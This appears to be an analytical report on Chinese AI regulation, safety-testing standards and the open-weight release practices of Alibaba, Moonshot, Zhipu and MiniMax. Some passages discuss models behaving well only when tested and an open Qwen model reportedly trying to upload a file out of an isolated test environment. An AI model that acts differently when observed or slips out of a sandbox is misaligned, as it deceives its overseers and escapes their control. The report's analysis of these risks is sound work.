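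RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 7 July, mentions two quite harsh ideas, limits on funding for AI startups and making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law. Neither appears in Announcement No. 48. Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the measures might be included in the next revision of the export catalogue, and that people in the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls.

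In a speech that July, Xi Jinping called for open source and for security and controllability in the same list, which left room for either outcome. The October draft treats published weights as open source and instead applies its controls to closed models, training data and whole companies.

The companies seem to have had some influence on this. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the discussions, told 玉渊谭天 that officials had kept adjusting the AI items as the industry changed, and that the published version included many of the companies' requests. They said the companies next wanted clearer instructions on how to comply. The account was defending the policy, so it was unlikely to quote lawyers whose clients' requests had been rejected. Still, the draft clearly moved in the labs' direction, from talk of keeping the best models at home to automatic licences for publishing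 them.

Other official statements since then point towards more control. On 3 November the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could in principle apply when weights are published, a step the CAC's filing doesn't cover.

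In the same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

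The essay has no legal force, and an official who takes it seriously might conclude either that China should publish fewer weights or that it should study them more openly. But anyone in Beijing who wants to slow open releases could now use the export rules to do so. The ministries could drop the automatic licence for open source or move the largest models from the restricted list to the prohibited one. Either step would require changing the catalogue or its accompanying policy. To learn about more releases in advance, including those of models below the thresholds, the commerce ministry would only need to issue a notice.

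## What do the state's tests look for?

Companies must assess their own chatbots before officials test them. The CAC keeps its own test questions secret, but the government has published detailed instructions for the self-assessment, including how many questions to ask and how many bad answers are allowed. The instructions deal mostly with forbidden, offensive or unlawful content. The current version contains nothing on weapons, malware or AI systems that deceive people.

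TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. It was a technical document with no legal force of its own. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that companies and regulators relied on it anyway because it was the only official text that set out the security assessment in any detail.

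In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed the 2024 document with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025). It has the 2024 document's title as its subtitle and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not mandatory. But its stated purpose includes supporting the filing and the tests, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy officials some other way. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud division helped draft it, and Zhipu had helped with the 2024 document.

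### The 31 risks

Both texts use the same list of 31 risks, in five groups. A company has to write test questions on every one of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 |
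| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defaming them, invading their privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

A foreign company would probably test for much of this too, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first group is distinctively Chinese. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on the first two groups. This fits Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which infers from the regulations that the government's top priority is to keep control of information.

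### Data, keywords and questions

The checks begin with the training data. Before a company collects text from a source, it must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source. It checks each source again after collecting the data and then filters what remains. It also needs several sources for each language and must mix a reasonable share of domestic data with any foreign data it uses.

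Then the company builds three tools:

- **A keyword list** with at least 10,000 entries, which the company updates every week. It needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination.
- **A bank of at least 2,000 test questions**, which should provoke the model into bad answers. The company updates it every month.
- **Two banks of at least 500 questions each** to test refusals. One contains questions that the model should refuse, and the other contains questions that it should answer.

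The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other things, so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics. The model has to recognise an innocent question about the political system and answer it acceptably, which is harder than refusing every political question.

The company draws samples from the data and the question banks and compares the results with these marks:

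| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
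| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 2025 standard makes the 90% mark for answers a requirement and gives the other marks as reference methods in an appendix.

The company writes the questions, draws the sample and grades the answers, or pays an outside agency to do so. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal side have to sign the report, though one person can hold two of these posts. A company could also admit missing a requirement, explain how it planned to comply, and conclude that it met the requirements in part. TC260 didn't state how officials should treat such a report.

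Both texts apply the 90% mark to the model's own output, before any further processing. But officials question a chatbot through test accounts, where the company's filter may be running, so they may be testing something safer than the open weights. On DeepSeek's own questions, for example, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time alone and 8.5% of the time with the filter. At the same rates on a question bank of the official kind, R1 would have failed without the filter and passed with it. DeepSeek's questions covered different harms, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 would have failed.

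### What a pass on 1,000 questions shows

Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions from its bank and the model gives 930 acceptable answers. The model passes with 70 bad answers, and would also have passed with 100.

The test measures a model's average behaviour on these questions quite well. A model that would give acceptable answers 88% of the time in the long run has only about a 3% chance of reaching the 900 acceptable answers needed to pass, while one that would do so 92% of the time has about a 99% chance. Because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, a 10% failure rate on the test doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

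However, a model can get a high average score while failing completely on particular subjects. If a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 20 on each of the 14 risks in the last three groups, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten questions on each of these risks. A model that answered every question on nine of them badly and everything else perfectly would still score about 91%. Neither text sets a separate pass mark for each risk.

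Rare failures are harder still to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 prompts of the kind in the bank. Each prompt then has a 0.999 chance of going well, and the chance that all 1,000 go well is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a chatbot fails on one in 1,000 prompts of a given kind, a test of 1,000 such prompts will miss the failure about 37% of the time. The company would need to test about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A chatbot that answers a million such prompts a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

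More questions wouldn't solve the problem, because no single answer, however dangerous, is enough to fail a model. In the 63% of cases where the dangerous answer does turn up, the company counts it as one of the 100 bad answers allowed. A working recipe for a nerve agent counts the same as a stereotype about people from Henan. A careful tester who found the recipe would stop the release whatever the overall score, and the company may well do so too, but the pass mark doesn't require it.

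In a staged release, 1,000 invited users sending 20 prompts each would produce 20,000 prompts. If those prompts triggered the failure at the same rate, one in 1,000, it would happen about 20 times and almost certainly at least once, though somebody would still have to notice it. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the prompts that cause the failure. If the question bank contains no such prompts, the test will miss the failure however large the sample.

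### The dangers that staged release should reveal

A developer who widens access slowly hopes to find out whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it deceives people, whether it takes actions that nobody authorised, and how people misuse it in large numbers. The two Chinese texts treat these dangers as follows:

| Danger | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A warning, no test | Nothing specific |
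| Writing malware | A warning, no test | Nothing specific |
| Deceiving people | A warning, no test | Nothing specific |
| Acting without permission | A warning about AI that copies or modifies itself, no test | Nothing specific |
| Misuse at scale | Monitoring of users, aimed at forbidden content | Monitoring of users, aimed at forbidden content |

The warnings in the 2024 document are all in one sentence of its general provisions. TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. But this sentence is in chapter 4 and the self-assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete its report without discussing any of these dangers.

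The 2025 standard, which companies now use, has no equivalent sentence, so it is less explicit about dangerous abilities than its predecessor. TC260 may have wanted only requirements that somebody could check, or it may have thought the subject better suited to the broader frameworks it had begun to publish.

Some of the 31 risks are broad enough to include a few dangerous requests. A company could file a question about making nerve gas under terrorism, danger to other people's health, or content that other laws prohibit. But such a question tests only whether the model refuses, and whether it can answer correctly matters more once people can download the weights and train the refusals away.

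Question banks are particularly unsuited to finding deception. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will give good answers and might behave differently afterwards. To detect this, testers would have to vary the test conditions, watch what the model does when it appears to be unobserved, or study its internal activity.

These tests are also a poor way to test agents, which do harm through their actions. An agent can delete a customer's files without writing anything offensive. The 2025 standard does require companies to look for backdoors in the model and to guard against attempts to manipulate it or steal its data. These checks protect the model from attackers but don't show how much the model would help an attacker.

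The texts come closer to staged release in their rules on large-scale misuse. The company has to check what users type, employ enough monitors for the size of the service, accept complaints, and retrain the model when it finds problems. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose the threshold.

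A company that does all this will learn a lot about people who try to get forbidden content, but it may learn much less about a fraud ring that uses hundreds of accounts to write polite, harmless-looking messages to pensioners. Those messages need not contain any forbidden words, so the company would have to look for patterns across accounts, which neither text specifically requires.

### Newer documents on frontier risks

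Chinese officials do discuss these dangers, mainly in documents that companies don't have to follow. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers nearly thirty risks, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a large step beyond version 1.0. Version 2.0 warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and recommends that developers keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training data. For AI that escapes human control, it suggests circuit breakers and a "one-click" way to intervene.

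It also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Flaws in a published model can spread to everything people build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". To address the spread of flaws, it proposes stronger assessment of them, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It doesn't say who should assess the flaws or whether a bad result should stop publication.

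The framework is guidance, so companies are not required to follow it. But Chinese guidance can turn into standards quickly. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the next nine months. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

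That speed hasn't yet produced a binding test for dangerous abilities. In mid-2026, Zhang and colleagues still found that catastrophic risk had entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. TC260's September 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI are another example. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, include cyberattacks that use AI, and recommend monitoring a model's inputs and outputs in real time. They help a company prepare for an emergency but don't require it to check beforehand whether its model could cause one.

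TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Officials who presented it acknowledged gaps in testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needed regular, professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Backdoors and weak guardrails matter for safety, but testing for them wouldn't measure how much a model could help somebody build a weapon.

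The closest thing to a binding rule concerns AI agents. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response centre warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, but only after many people already had it.

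In July the national standards administration approved work on a *mandatory* safety standard for agent products and services offered to the public. Xinhua reported that it would address information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and agents that depart from what the user intended. It is also meant to provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The standard was still being drafted in July, but if the final text keeps that purpose, it could require companies to test whether an agent acts without permission, which staged release should also help reveal. The standard might again not cover a lab that only publishes the weights of a model on which others build agents.

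### Could officials test for other dangers?

Some people who accept that the current tests focus on content still see them as a useful start. Zhang and colleagues, who want the filing to include tests for dangerous abilities, note that China already has numerical pass marks and monitoring after launch. A country that had never tested chatbots would have to create both from scratch.

The argument is strong on the administrative side. Companies and officials are used to waiting for a result before a launch. The CAC's own questions are secret, so some may already cover malware. Chinese institutions can also do at least some of the technical work. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked research institute, reported tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often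 people without expertise could get complete attack code.

Expertise in checking content carries over less well to testing for dangerous capabilities. A trained reader can usually tell within a minute whether an answer insults a martyr. Testers need biologists to judge whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and ideally an experiment that compares people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. A cyber test needs simulated networks where the model can try an attack over many steps. Sheehan and Singer thought in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's.

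Testing for dangerous abilities would also require a different method. Content tests estimate how often a model gives a bad answer, and officials can tolerate some bad answers. A 90% pass mark would make no sense when the aim is to find the worst that a determined person could get out of the model. Testers would have to work like attackers, which experience with keyword lists doesn't teach.

The training data rules would be the easiest part to adapt to cover weapons risks. Companies already sample each source, reject the bad ones and filter the rest against an official list of risks. TC260 could add to that list the weapons material that its own framework recommends leaving out of training data. The protection would remain in downloaded copies of a model, though someone would have to decide which biology papers to exclude.

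## Does the filing slow frequent releases? Alibaba's Qwen models

Alibaba launched five generations of its Qwen models between February and November 2026, although officials usually take two to five months to accept a filing. This is possible because the filing covers a service, such as Alibaba's Qwen app, and officials don't seem to require a new one each time the company changes the model behind it. The filing probably delays a company's first chatbot much more than its later models.

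### The release record

The table lists the main releases. Model size is the number of parameters, and the largest models use only a fraction of them for each word. Most of the 2026 dates come from Alibaba's announcements and the Qwen team's online release log.

| Date | Model | Size | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | Published, mostly Apache 2.0 |
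| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Undisclosed | Withheld |
| March 2025 | QwQ-32B | 32 billion | Published, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 235 billion | Published, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Withheld |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5, largest open version | 397 billion | Published, Apache 2.0 |
| Soon afterwards | Qwen3.5, three medium versions | 27, 35 and 122 billion | Published, Apache 2.0 |
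| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Undisclosed | Withheld |
| 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Published |
| 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Undisclosed | Withheld |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Published on 12 August, custom licence |
| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Published, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902, an update | Undisclosed | Withheld |
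| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Withheld |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a model.

Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, counting all sizes and variants, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The national list held 1,245 filed services from all companies at the end of October 2026, so separate entries for all the Qwen models would equal more than a third of that total.

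### Has the filing delayed any launch?

If we take 22 April as the release date of Qwen3.6, the gaps between the 2026 generations were 65, 28, 75 and 105 days, an average of 68. The fastest filings take about two months.

A company can release models frequently even if the filing delays each one. Suppose it finishes a model every month and each filing takes three months. If it submits each model as soon as it's ready, it will get an approval every month after the first wait. It then releases as often as it would without the filing, but each model is three months old at launch. Release frequency therefore can't rule out a delay to individual launches, but Alibaba's record shows little sign of one.

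On 3 August, Alibaba (2026) opened Qwen3.8-Max to developers through its API and to users of its workplace app, QwenWork, and promised to publish the weights the following week. A public service needs a filing, while publishing weights apparently doesn't. If the filing had been holding the model back, Alibaba could have published the weights first and opened the service months later. Instead, it opened the service first and published the weights nine days later.

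The next update is better evidence. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* describes a new version of the hosted model with better coding and image skills. Its name suggests a date of 2 September, 30 days after the original launch. To complete even a two-month filing by then, Alibaba would have had to submit the finished update in early July, a month before it launched the original version.

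Alibaba added Qwen4-Max to its existing consumer app on launch day in November, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. Existing users in China got the new model without Alibaba opening a new service.

Officials may still look at a big company's new models informally, before or after launch, without outsiders knowing.

### One entry, many models

The public registry can't show whether filing slows Alibaba's releases. In 2025 the company released Qwen3, a coding model, an image model and a version that handles speech, but Qian found that the registry lists the whole line as one entry called "Qwen", just as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one.

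Trivium China counted 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliates by April 2025, but this high number seems to reflect the company's many products. Qian reports that Alibaba has put AI into its shopping site Taobao, its food delivery service and its office software DingTalk, and that it runs an AI browser called Quark. Its filings cover a wider range of uses than those of any other big developer.

As the launch of R1 showed, the rules don't make clear when a company must file a changed model again. According to Qian, the lighter algorithm filing was supposed to track model updates but rarely did. The 2024 document from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, told companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. Under that wording, the company decides which updates are important.

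Officials' practice also supports this conclusion. The CAC recorded only one changed filing for September and October 2026. That filing can account for at most one company's new model, and the company may not have been Alibaba.

Local subsidies also hint that officials don't accept each new version as a fresh filing. Dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing, according to Qian, and one Shanghai district raised its maximum from 2 million to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Companies would therefore have a reason to file every new version if they could, but new filings from the leading developers slowed in 2025 while those companies kept releasing models. This is only weak evidence about Qwen, because the money matters much less to Alibaba than to a startup.

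If a filing covers whatever model the service runs, an update can also reach other companies' products without a new test. Most apps call Qwen by name through Alibaba's API. According to Alibaba Cloud's page for Qwen3.7-Max, the plain name "qwen3.7-max" gives developers the version dated 20 May 2026. If Alibaba later assigns the name to a newer version, every app that uses the name gets the new model. Those apps only had to register locally because the underlying model had already passed the filing, and their users may then be using a version that officials never tested.

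The arrangement also favours companies that started early. Alibaba began launching generative AI services in 2022, before the other major developers in Qian's data, and Zhipu and MiniMax filed almost a year ahead of the other startups. A newcomer has to hold back a finished model until officials accept its first chatbot, and during those months an established rival can replace its own model once or twice.

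Quick updates can help a company learn a lot if it carefully tests each one, and OpenAI's iterative deployment relies on a series of modest steps. But outsiders rarely see such tests. The consultancy SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese developers from 2021 to September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). It found public safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by the day of release. Companies may have run tests that they never published, so the count doesn't show how many models were released untested.

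### Small models open, flagships closed

For most of this period Alibaba has published its small and medium models and kept its largest, "Max", for paying customers. In January 2025 it published two Qwen2.5 models, one for reading images and one for long documents, but offered Qwen2.5-Max only as a service. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes the same split that autumn, when Alibaba withheld Qwen3-Max but published a version of Qwen3 that handles images.

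This makes commercial sense. A company that runs a 27-billion-parameter model on its own machine, or even a compressed copy on a laptop, probably wouldn't have bought much computing from Alibaba anyway. The free model makes Qwen familiar to its developers, who may later pay for something bigger. Hardly anyone can run a model with trillions of parameters at home, so an open Max model would mainly benefit rival cloud companies that could sell access to it.

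Size alone doesn't determine which Qwen models Alibaba releases openly. VentureBeat reported that three of the four medium Qwen3.5 models came out under Apache 2.0, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-Flash, a cheap model for routine work, seemed to be available only through Alibaba's API. If Alibaba withheld models because they were dangerous, it would have had little reason to hold back Flash while publishing a 397-billion-parameter model of the same generation.

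In spring 2026 Alibaba became more closed. It did not openly release its two strongest Qwen3.6 models, only less capable ones, or later Qwen3.7-Max, and it started charging for access to its coding tool, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes.

Then, in August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Webster calls this a return to open weights for Max models, but *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary of the Qwen4-Max launch for Korean developers, describes it as the first Max model whose weights Alibaba published. The release was a return only in that Alibaba was again publishing the weights of its best model.

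Under the new licence, a business that sells access to the model, or an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months, according to eWeek. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B kept the permissive Apache terms. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model* cites two people familiar with the company's plans, who said it would ask major users for a share of their revenue. The article also describes similar terms for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which apply to anyone who earns over $20 million a year by selling the model as a service.

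These terms would have let Alibaba collect money from rival clouds while still getting the publicity of an open release. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) called the licence "a platform play, not a gift". A licence also gives Alibaba the names of its largest outside hosts. It could in principle require them to watch for misuse, but the reported conditions concern revenue.

Three months later, Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, which has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba has promised to publish only smaller Qwen4 models and has not said when.

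### Evidence that money drove these choices

The most direct evidence is a 30 January 2026 article in the Chinese outlet The Paper, cited by Cheung and Wang. It reported that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while the company's managers cared more about API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

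This is a second-hand account of an internal dispute, and Alibaba's later releases suggest that neither side won outright. Seventeen days after the article, Alibaba (2026) published the large Qwen3.5 model and said it matched the much bigger Qwen3-Max, which was still closed. Alibaba withheld its best models in the spring, opened one in August and kept the next one closed in November.

Alibaba Cloud's article on the launch of Qwen3.7-Max in May reported that the chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected annual recurring revenue from models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the June quarter and reach 30 billion by the end of the year. Annual recurring revenue is what current customers would pay over a year at their present rate. Because Alibaba wants to triple this revenue in six months, it has an obvious reason to keep its best model on its own servers.

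The newsletter AI Central makes this argument about the Qwen3.6 models. It points to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of over 40% a year. It also describes Wukong, a platform of AI agents for businesses that Alibaba launched in March, through which it planned to sell Qwen3.6-Plus to DingTalk's 20 million users.

The targets can't explain every decision, because Alibaba already had them when it published Qwen3.8-Max. Competition might explain that release, since Moonshot had put the weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July, a week before Alibaba's announcement, and a closed model would have looked less attractive beside it. But Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

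One possible difference is Qwen4-Max's new design, which makes it cheaper to run. It uses 71 billion parameters at a time instead of 95 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the average cost of a task on Alibaba's own test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Alibaba cut its prices, passing on some of the saving. If it had published the weights, every rival cloud could have offered the same savings. That may be why it didn't, but Alibaba hasn't explained the decision.

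The export rules may have added a little paperwork, but they probably weren't the deciding reason Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. The model was Alibaba's first flagship after the registration duty took effect on 16 October, and it is above the size limit of 2 trillion parameters. But DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases within days, and the commerce ministry had promised automatic licences for them later. Alibaba had also withheld most of its earlier Max models, when no such rule existed.

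### Does Alibaba give a safety reason?

Alibaba doesn't seem to have given a safety reason for withholding any of these models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, published when the model launched in September 2025, describes its size, training and test scores and explains how developers can buy access. According to the Korean summary *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, the launch post for Qwen4-Max didn't discuss the Max model's weights.

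Alibaba did describe safety work on Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that the company removed training data that would make the model better at attacking computers, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba presented these steps as improvements to the model and didn't link them to its decision to keep the weights closed. Radar Digital reports that Alibaba's internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly help people carry out dangerous tasks. If that is right, Alibaba had no strong safety reason to withhold the weights.

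Filtering the training data is one of the few precautions that remain in place after a model is downloaded, but Alibaba reported it for a model that it kept on its own servers. Filtering matters more for the smaller Qwen4 models, which anyone will be able to download.

### What a closed flagship allows

Because Alibaba hosts Qwen4-Max, it can monitor the model and withdraw it. If a researcher finds a serious flaw, Alibaba can replace the model that day, and every app that calls it through the API gets the replacement. Alibaba has these powers whether it keeps the model closed to sell more cloud computing or because it is worried about weapons.

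As Stan notes, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in October that Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. When Alibaba corrects an open model, the correction reaches copies that people have already downloaded only if they choose to install it.

As with GPT-2, the protection lasts only until someone publishes an equivalent model. About five months after Qwen3-Max, Alibaba released an open model that matched it by the company's own comparison. Qwen4-Max had open competition from the start. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, while the open model Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max did better on other coding tests, but people who wanted to misuse a strong open model could already get one.

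A company that withholds weights for safety should publish them only when it has evidence that the risk is acceptable, while one that withholds them for revenue can publish them as soon as it finds a better way to make money. When Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, it hosted the model for nine days before publishing the weights. Although this had the form of a small staged release, Alibaba had promised on the first day to publish them, before it could have learned anything from the wider public's use of the model.

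Alibaba gave Qwen4-Max a limited preview from 11 November and opened it to everyone five days later. Five days is enough to find a fault that many users run into, but probably not a slow fraud scheme or a rare dangerous answer. Because the weights stayed closed, Alibaba could still respond if it found one of these in December.

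## Do the labs hold models back themselves? Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

Alibaba keeps many of its best models on its own cloud, but Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax mostly publish theirs. In 2025 the three startups published each new flagship's weights at launch or within days. They have become a little more cautious since. Moonshot now hosts a flagship for about eleven days before it publishes the weights, and in October 2026 it published a model after deliberately limiting its hacking ability. Zhipu says it released a model in stages in August.

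### What makes a model agentic

All three companies now concentrate on *agentic* models, which take a goal, make a plan and work through it with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the software around it (often called a harness) runs the command and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. This can go on for hundreds of steps.

Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model specifically for such work. According to its paper *Kimi K2* (2025), the company generated a large set of practice tasks that involve tools. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, in both real and simulated environments.

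Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes what the model could do by October 2026. In an internal test, K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human over 167 assignments, with 420 independent reviews. The simulated person at first collapsed within seconds but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the reward didn't improve the arm movements, the model tested how the simulator itself behaved instead.

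Publishing the weights of an agentic model is riskier than publishing those of a chatbot. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot still needs skill and time to carry it out, while an agentic model can do much of the work itself. Someone who runs a downloaded copy also chooses the harness and can remove any step that requires human approval. Harnesses are easy to swap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot ran most of its tests of the model inside Claude Code, a coding tool made by its rival Anthropic.

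Long tasks also magnify small improvements. Suppose an attack on a company network takes 32 steps, as in the simulation that Britain's AI Security Institute uses, and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the attack in about 19% of attempts:

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

At a 99% success rate per step, it will succeed in about 72% of attempts. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step, but they show a weakness in the argument that frequent open releases are a gradual approach. A new model can score only slightly higher on short tests and still be the first that usually finishes a long attack.

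### What the three labs published

| Launch | Model | Total size (parameters) | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | At launch | Apache 2.0 |
| 11 July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | At launch | Modified MIT |
| 28 July 2025 | GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | 355 billion | At launch | MIT |
| 30 September 2025 | GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | 355 billion | Within days | MIT |
| 27 October 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | At launch | MIT |
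| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | At launch | Modified MIT |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 27 July | Moonshot's own |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 4 November | Moonshot's own |

K2 Thinking is a version of K2 that reasons between tool calls. Moonshot said it could make 200 to 300 calls in a row without human help.

Most of the 2025 licences imposed almost no conditions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the one condition Moonshot added to the MIT licence for K2. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. For K3, Moonshot wrote its own licence, with commercial terms for companies that earn over $20 million a year by selling the model as a service. Neither condition limits what people may do with the model.

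Open releases sometimes spread slowly. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that a month after K2 Thinking came out, developers had downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 at the same age. Slow adoption limits early exposure, but a lab can't count on it, and a skilled attacker has to download the model only once to misuse it.

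Zhipu and MiniMax have also kept publishing weights in 2026, including those of Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

### Eleven days between launch and download

Moonshot changed its routine with Kimi K3. It opened the model to users through its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. The gap was also about eleven days for K3.1 Pro, which launched on 23 October in Europe and 24 October in Beijing. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) gives the Beijing date.

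In principle, this is a staged release, since Moonshot could watch how people used the model, fix or withdraw it, and still cancel the release of the weights. But like Alibaba with Qwen3.8-Max, Moonshot set the deadline for each model's weights before it could learn anything from the public's use of that model. In its K3.1 Pro post, it promised the weights "by Nov 4" and published them that day. K3's weights also came out on the last day of the period Moonshot had announced.

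The launch announcement for K3.1 Pro gives the date but doesn't explain the wait, and Maier's detailed summary of it mentions no explanation either. Outsiders can only guess which of several possible reasons applies.

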